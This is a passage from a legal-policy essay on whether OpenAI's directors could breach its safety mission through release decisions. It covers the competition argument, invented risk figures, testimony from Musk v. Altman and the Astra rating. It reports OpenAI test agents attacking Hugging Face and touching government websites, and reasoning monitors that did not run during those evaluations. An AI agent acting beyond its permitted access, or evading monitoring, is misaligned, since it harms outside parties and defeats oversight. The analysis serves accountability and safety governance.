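Both statements defend taking money from investors, not weakening safeguards, since a company can raise billions of dollars and still delay a release by three months. The letter to Bonta also included a statement that the nonprofit was committed to ensuring that OpenAI "leads the industry in AI safety", which he could quote if OpenAI lowered its safeguards towards those of a rival.

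The need for capital can still put pressure on safety decisions, because investors may attach conditions to their money. Obsolete reported that SoftBank had invested $30 billion with a right to take back $10 billion if OpenAI's restructuring did not go ahead. If an investor set a similar condition on a model's launch date, the directors could describe meeting it as essential to the mission. Obsolete also questioned how badly OpenAI's old structure had hurt its fundraising. The letter said many investors had declined to join recent rounds because of that structure, but Bloomberg had reported that one of those rounds was oversubscribed.

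### The promise to stop competing

To support its case for capital, OpenAI's letter quoted the OpenAI Charter's statement that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. The letter did not mention a promise in the Charter that limits the competition argument. OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that shares its values if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The Charter suggests that this might typically apply when the project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

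The competition argument is about careless rivals, so OpenAI's promise does not directly contradict it. But the promise shows that OpenAI did not regard winning as part of its mission. A director who wants to release a model early because a rival is ahead should first ask how careful that rival is.

OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious, which gives it a reason to find fault. Anthropic would be hard to classify. It has a safety framework and a public benefit purpose, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Anthropic found evidence that its models had broken into real systems during testing.

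Although the promise is not in OpenAI Group's certificate, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report that it still stands by the promise, and to explain how it has prepared to keep it. If OpenAI has made no preparations, its directors will find it harder to claim that they had no choice but to compete.

### How much danger a second model adds

Suppose the chance that someone uses an unprotected model to start an outbreak is 25 in 10,000, which is high enough that a company without a rival should delay the release. Now suppose a rival has a similar model. All the figures in this table are invented.

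| What happens | Chance of an outbreak | Expected deaths | Lives saved by earlier treatments | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival releases without safeguards and the company waits | 25 in 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 500 lives lost |
| Both release without safeguards | 26 in 10,000 | 2,600 | 2,300 | 300 lives lost |
| Both wait and release with safeguards | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 lives lost |

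If the rival is going to release its model anyway, the company's release adds only 100 expected deaths, because an amateur who wants to make a weapon needs only one model. The benefit also shrinks, because drug researchers can use the rival's model too. Directors would be wrong to count only the extra deaths but credit their own model with all 2,000 lives saved. In the table, the company's release saves 300 extra lives, so releasing saves a net 200 lives compared with waiting. If it saved fewer than 100 extra lives, waiting would be better.

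The best result is for both companies to wait. If only one releases, 500 lives are lost, whichever one it is. A company that cares only about the mission should therefore do the same as its rival if it knows what the rival will do. If it is unsure, then on these figures it should release only if the chance that the rival will release is above two-thirds. A vague fear of being overtaken does not meet that standard, which is a good reason for OpenAI's rule that it must confirm what the rival has done.

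This calculation also assumes that the company can't influence the rival. If the rival would have waited but releases its model because the company did, the company has helped create the danger it cites to justify its own release.

The company's release probably adds little danger when the two models have similar abilities, the same people can use both, and the rival's model is already public. It adds much more when the company's model is more capable. If releasing both models raised the chance of an outbreak to 50 in 10,000, the company would add 2,500 expected deaths, as many as if it had no rival. The competition argument is therefore weakest for the company with the most dangerous model, which may well be the market leader.

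Small additions also accumulate. If ten more developers each added 1 in 10,000 to the rival's 25, the total would rise to 35 in 10,000 and expected deaths would increase by 1,000. Each developer could call its own share negligible, much like the private schools that denied responsibility for the harm they caused collectively.

The table leaves out the value of staying among the leading developers, which is the hardest value to estimate. Suppose the directors believe that keeping their place improves humanity's chance of surviving AGI by 1 in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 80,000 lives saved, far more than any other figure in the example, but nobody could show that the true improvement isn't zero.

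### Whether a delay is as costly as directors fear

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is some evidence that a leading developer can wait despite competition. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on some of the training that prepares models for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios. In November, OpenAI wrote that it was holding back the model GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

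OpenAI remained one of the leading developers. Two weeks is much shorter than three months, and the effects of holding back a model may take longer to appear. But directors who claim that a short delay would ruin the company now have to explain why these delays did not.

Rivals may also change their behaviour. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first one. In September 2026, OpenAI called for international standards, partly to solve collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. If a board treats a rival's careless release as inevitable, it should be able to explain what it did to prevent one.

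### When the argument is a protected judgement

Competition with a careless rival is a rational reason to choose one way of pursuing a mission over another. If directors without a conflict of interest studied the rival's safeguards, estimated the added danger and considered a restricted release, a Delaware court would probably defer to them. They would not have to prove that the rival would have gone ahead.

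Even if the argument justifies the release, directors may not knowingly break California's SB 53 because a rival breaks it too, or let the company tell the public that a missing safeguard is in place. If OpenAI's directors had the evidence to use the adjustment clause but released the model without an announcement, a court could reasonably ask what they wanted to hide.

Directors who cite competition as a mission-based reason for a risky release might be hiding a financial motive, which is difficult to detect because a company that loses its lead usually loses sales too. Anthropic's directors have less reason to hide such a motive, because they may openly weigh stockholders' interests. The difference between a mission-based and a financial motive is crucial for OpenAI Group's directors, because the mission-only rule lets them rely on the company's lead only to the extent that it benefits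 humanity.

Suppose an OpenAI director sincerely believes that the company must keep up with a careless rival, but also wants the $2 billion in sales that a three-month delay would cost. Under the ordinary business judgment rule, these mixed motives would rarely matter. Read literally, the mission-only rule forbids them even if the director would have voted the same way for the mission alone, though a court might hesitate to condemn such a vote.

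One way to separate the motives is to look at how the directors treated an option that would keep the technical lead but give up the revenue, such as offering the model free to hospitals and drug companies until the safeguard was ready. If they rejected this only because it would earn nothing, their concern was probably not the rival's carelessness. They might answer that the company needs revenue to pay for computing power. That is a fair answer in principle, but they would have to explain why a company that can raise tens of billions of dollars could not manage without three months of sales from one model.

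### Whether it could justify any release

Critics can object that, under this argument, a company would never have to hold back a release. It always has a rival, each new model can seem to add only a little danger, and directors can set the value of staying ahead as high as they need to justify the release. Every developer can also make the same argument about the others, so all of them could release dangerous models while each blamed the rest.

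The objection is a good reason to ask directors what would have made them wait. They might say they would have waited if the rival had added a safeguard, or if the company's own model had turned out much more dangerous than the rival's. If they can't think of anything, they were not judging how best to pursue the mission. They would also be in a weak position under *Oberly v. Kirby* if the release clearly threatened the charity's goals, because a rival's carelessness does not make a 1 in 10 chance of a million extra deaths acceptable.

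But the argument is sometimes correct, even though people can misuse it. On the figures in the table, a board that is sure the rival will release does better by releasing too. The belief that careful developers should stay at the frontier also predates these disputes. It appears in the 2018 OpenAI Charter, and Anthropic's founders built their company on a similar belief. A court is therefore unlikely to call it irrational. The directors will find it harder to connect that general belief to their decision, because a company can be right to stay at the frontier and still have no good reason to release this model three months before its safeguard is ready.

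## Evidence that a release decision breached the mission

Directors can claim that they released a model to keep a careful developer at the frontier, even if a critic says they did it for the sales. A court would have to settle the dispute from documents and testimony. A claimant in a civil case normally has to show only that a fact is more likely than not, but even that is difficult when the company holds most of the records.

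### What a claimant would have to prove

A single release can involve up to three kinds of breach:

- **Framework:** the company does not do what its published framework requires.
- **Sound process:** people skip a review, ignore a warning or supervise badly, whether or not the framework covers the matter.
- **Purpose:** directors act for a reason the mission does not allow, stop pursuing the mission, or approve something that clearly threatens it.

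A claimant who proves that staff skipped a review may still fail to prove that anyone abandoned the mission, because breaching the framework and breaching the mission require different evidence. Much of that evidence is private.

| Evidence | What it could prove | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Documents linking the framework to the mission | The company treated the framework as its way of pursuing the mission | The certificate, the OpenAI Charter and tax returns are public; the Safety and Security Committee's (SSC's) contract and written consent are not |
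| Board papers and minutes | What directors knew, and when | Private; stockholders can inspect some, and an attorney general can subpoena them |
| Review records and staff testimony | Staff bypassed a required review | Private, unless an employee comes forward or the company publishes a report |
| Emails, messages and private notes | Directors or managers acted for money | Almost always private until a subpoena or lawsuit |
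| Expert evidence on nonprofit practice | The board fell short of what careful charities do | The claimant can hire an expert, who will still need the private facts |
| Test results, risk estimates and incident reports | Actual or probable harm | Companies publish some results but rarely the data behind them |

Minutes are usually the best evidence of what directors knew because they record the date and who was present. If a serious risk does not appear in the minutes, a court may infer that the board did not discuss it. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's restructuring agreements require directors who sit on both of its boards to take yearly training on their duties to each, which creates another useful record. A director who attended could hardly claim not to know that safety decisions must serve only the mission. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed that the training took place.

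Proof of motive usually depends on a lawsuit. During Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, the jury saw emails, diary entries and text messages (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). TechYes (2026) described thousands of pages of evidence that became public before the trial, including parts of depositions, which are interviews under oath. One of these documents was a 52-page memo that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and then chief scientist, had sent to the board's independent directors, as he confirmed in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Such a memo helps a claimant because the directors who received it cannot plausibly deny that they were warned of its contents.

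Claimants in one case may need a court order to obtain evidence from another. Four days after the verdict, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) reported that a judge had ordered OpenAI to give the claimants in separate copyright cases depositions by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive.

Legal advice is even harder to obtain because a company can normally keep it confidential, even if it could show that directors knew a release would break a safety law. But if directors defend themselves by claiming that their lawyers approved the release, they generally have to disclose the advice.

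Some evidence of motive is public but weak. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both of OpenAI's boards in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain called this a possible conflict of interest. To use the conflict as evidence against a particular release, a claimant would have to show that the director's company stood to gain something important from that release.

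Harm is easiest to prove after it has happened. Before then, a claimant needs experts to estimate its probability, and a court may restrict what they can discuss. Musk's side called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, to testify about the risks of AI, but the judge had barred discussion of existential threats, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. A model's danger would be far more relevant in a case about releasing it, so another judge might allow more testimony about it.

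The experts would still disagree. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", which Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) took to mean that there is no clear-cut way to test their safety. That helps both a claimant who argues for caution and directors who say nobody could have known the true risk.

### The GPT-4 test in India

The jury in *Musk v. Altman* heard about two AI models that allegedly skipped a safety review. Press accounts do not always distinguish between them, so readers can easily mistake testimony about one model for testimony about the other.

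Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes what seems to be the same body as a joint safety committee of OpenAI and Microsoft, and adds that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the India test.

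The other allegation concerned a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, claimed that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified, apparently about the same release, that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth. Messages from the company's lawyers would be better evidence of what they had approved.

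Neither event could have breached the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI published its first version in December 2023, after both had happened.

A claimant would have a much better case that the India test breached sound process. The model reached users before OpenAI's review body had finished reviewing it. Campbell said this model did not pose a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". She was right that a company should not wait for a dangerous model before following its own procedures. But Microsoft deployed the model, so the claimant would have to find out whether anyone at OpenAI knew about the test beforehand or agreed to it.

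Tasha McCauley, another former director, said in video testimony that OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors only if its managers kept the board informed. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Toner testified that she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter.

This evidence is more damaging to Altman than to the directors. They could hardly be blamed for failing to stop a test nobody had told them about. But once they suspected they were not getting reliable information, they had to act, and in November 2023 they dismissed him. He returned within days, and McCauley resigned. Directors who joined later and knew this history would have less excuse for relying on the chief executive's word without checking it.

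Molo asked Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, former Columbia Law School dean David Schizer, to assume certain facts and say whether a nonprofit's board should accept them. One question concerned a missing safety review. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety is a core part of OpenAI's mission. Press accounts differ on whether this question was about Microsoft's test or GPT-4 Turbo, though The Mendocino Voice reports that it was GPT-4 Turbo.

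Schizer's answer supports a claim of bad process whichever model the question concerned. But he assumed a fact, so his answer does not prove it, and he testified about customary practice, which a charity can depart from without breaking the law. Under cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer stressed that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he did not need to, which is fair if the question is whether a board should insist on a review. A claimant would need a different expert to prove that a release was likely to harm humanity.

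OpenAI called its own experts. John Coates, a Harvard law professor, said Schizer was repeatedly wrong and challenged his view that OpenAI's nonprofit had received unfair terms in its financial deals. Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer, examined the 100 largest American charities and found that 92% had for-profit subsidiaries, according to Local News Matters. Hemel's finding is a good answer to the claim that OpenAI's structure was improper in itself, but it does not explain why a model would go without a safety review.

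The cross-examination of Campbell also helped OpenAI. She agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI took a better approach to safety than Musk's company xAI. This makes it harder to portray OpenAI as having given up on safety, although it does not excuse a missed review. She also acknowledged that commercial AI products need enormous computing power, but said that this power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

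Campbell's broader complaint is closer to a breach of purpose. OpenAI dissolved her team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and another team that worked on keeping AI under human control. She thought the mission would be difficult to achieve without such work. OpenAI could answer that other teams did the work. Its witness Joshua Achiam, the company's "chief futurist", testified that it was deeply committed to safety, but he also admitted that he had held OpenAI shares worth more than $10 million. Schizer had a financial interest too, since Musk's side had paid him at least $300,000 for his work. A court would normally give more weight to records from the time than to either man's opinion.

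On its own, the India test is weak evidence of a breach of purpose, because the model posed limited danger and no known message shows that anyone at OpenAI skipped the review to make money. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so nobody ruled on what the safety evidence proved.

### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during internal testing, so it concerns OpenAI's decision to keep testing its models, not a decision to release one. It is still the best public record of how the company responds to safety warnings, because OpenAI has published dated details of what its staff knew and did. Not For Private Gain collected them from the company's reports and from press coverage:

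- **May:** a team noticed unusual activity by agents in different tests but did not understand its significance.
- **27 June:** staff responding to the activity linked it to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required".
- **4 July:** the agents' activity crashed an internal server, which the company then patched.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed that it had been the victim of an attack, several days after the attack itself.
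- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible.

The evidence of bad process is strong. Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, and the warning of 27 June and the decision to resume only three days after the crash give real support to that view. OpenAI has also acknowledged that the tools it uses to monitor models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", although it had previously emphasised the importance of monitoring models used inside the company.

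Whether OpenAI breached its framework is less clear. The Preparedness Framework also covers internal use, so a critic could argue that its safeguards should have applied. OpenAI could reply that it tests models to find out how dangerous they are and cannot know every necessary safeguard beforehand. To resolve this, a claimant would need to know how OpenAI had rated each model when the tests began, what the framework required at that rating, and who decided those requirements had been met.

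There is a bigger gap in the evidence for a claim that OpenAI breached its purpose. The advice of 27 June came from staff who were not directors, and no public record shows that the directors saw it. It is also not known whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier failures. One employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". That would be important evidence if it came from a report to the board before the attack, but much less important if it was a later remark.

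A claimant would most want the messages about resuming the tests on 7 July. If managers had written that they could not miss a launch date, that would be evidence of a commercial motive, but if they had written that the patch had solved the problem, the decision would look like an honest mistake, even if a careless one. To show a breach of the mission-only rule, the claimant would also have to connect the commercial motive to OpenAI Group's directors. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack, but the timing does not prove why he left.

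The attack harmed another company, so a claimant would not have to rely on a forecast of harm. But that harm was far less serious than the harms the framework aims to prevent. The attack is better evidence of poor supervision than of an activity that threatened humanity.

OpenAI's conduct after the attack also counts in its favour. It published a technical report on 26 August, gave the SSC oversight of its investigation, and continued to look for other incidents. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that this wider review led OpenAI to disclose that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites. The company said it had strengthened its safeguards and notified the organisations affected.

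These steps do not excuse the earlier failures. But American courts generally do not let claimants use safety improvements made after an accident to prove that the earlier conduct was careless, partly because doing so might discourage companies from making them. So a claimant would have to rely on the warnings OpenAI had before the attack. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and any messages he obtains could become public as evidence in court.

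### Rating Astra "Critical" without written safeguards

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, although its framework still specified no safeguards for models at that level. That omission went against only a stated expectation, so it does not by itself prove that OpenAI breached the framework.

A more important rule requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has worked out suitable safeguards. OpenAI could argue that the rule lets it continue once it has chosen those safeguards, even if it has not published them in the framework.

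By 18 August, OpenAI had made a preliminary determination that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities. It paused some of its training and evaluation and promised new safeguards. Its measures for Astra included limits on the model's access to networks and tools and stronger protection against theft. On 28 August, it restarted its largest training run, and it said it planned to release Astra "soon".

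A claimant would have to find out whether any development of Astra continued after OpenAI should have recognised that the model was Critical but before it had settled on these safeguards. The pause covered "some" work, so other work may have continued during that time. The claimant would need the dated test results, the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and the records of what OpenAI was training each day, which are not normally public. A breach would be easy to show if the group had concluded in July that Astra was Critical and work had continued unchanged, but OpenAI would have a good defence if the group had reached that conclusion only on 1 September, after OpenAI had chosen the safeguards.

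The process looks flawed but much better than the one before the Hugging Face attack. Not For Private Gain is right that a company should write its safeguards before it needs them, when it is under less pressure to release a particular model. OpenAI had more than 16 months to do so between publishing the framework and making the designation. But improvised safeguards can still be good, and a claimant would need technical evidence that these were inadequate. OpenAI also recognised the possible danger before release, announced it and slowed its work.

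Those facts make a breach of purpose hard to argue. The pauses delayed OpenAI, and the Critical rating exposed it to stricter requirements than a High rating would have. A company that cared only about revenue would have had a strong reason to choose the lower rating. A critic could answer that a lower rating would have been hard to defend so soon after the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI may have paused to protect its reputation. That is possible, but a claimant would have to prove it, and OpenAI's later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra makes it less likely.

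Documents about Astra's design could change this assessment. Not For Private Gain mentions a rumour that the model uses a technique that makes it smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. The rumour proves nothing, but emails showing that OpenAI Group's directors knew of such a trade-off and accepted it to save money would be much better evidence of a breach of purpose than the missing update to the framework.

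### Four versions of one decision

None of these three records shows what the directors knew or why they acted, which is the evidence a court would most need. The example of the model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon makes it easier to see why that evidence matters.

Suppose the board approves the release without the safeguard that the framework requires. The board is either informed, meaning it has read the test results and considered releasing the model only to hospitals, or uninformed, meaning it never asked for the results, although managers would have provided them. Its main reason is either to help patients sooner or to earn $2 billion in sales. In all four cases, the chance of an outbreak is about 1 in 1,000, no director has a personal stake in the release, and no statute requires the safeguard.

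The company breaks its framework the same way in all four versions, but the legal results differ. Motive matters more at OpenAI Group than at Anthropic because of the mission-only rule. If OpenAI Group's directors knew about that rule and deliberately ignored it, they acted in bad faith, even if they studied the risks carefully.

Directors who sincerely wanted to help patients may still have been grossly negligent if they never asked about the danger. A court could then suspend the release, though the usual clause excusing carelessness would probably protect the directors from paying damages.

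| Board | Main reason | Likely result at OpenAI Group | Likely result at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | To benefit humanity | No breach of purpose; the court defers to the directors | No breach; the safe harbor protects the directors |
| Informed | Revenue | Probably a breach of purpose, because the directors broke the mission-only rule; bad faith if they did so knowingly | Probably no breach if the directors also weighed the public benefit |
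| Uninformed | To benefit humanity | Probably a breach of the duty of care, but not of purpose; a court could suspend the release, but damages are unlikely | Much the same, because the safe harbor requires an informed decision |
| Uninformed | Revenue | Probably a breach of both care and purpose; damages are possible if the directors acted in bad faith | Probably a breach of the duty of care; a court could suspend the release, but damages are unlikely without separate proof of bad faith |
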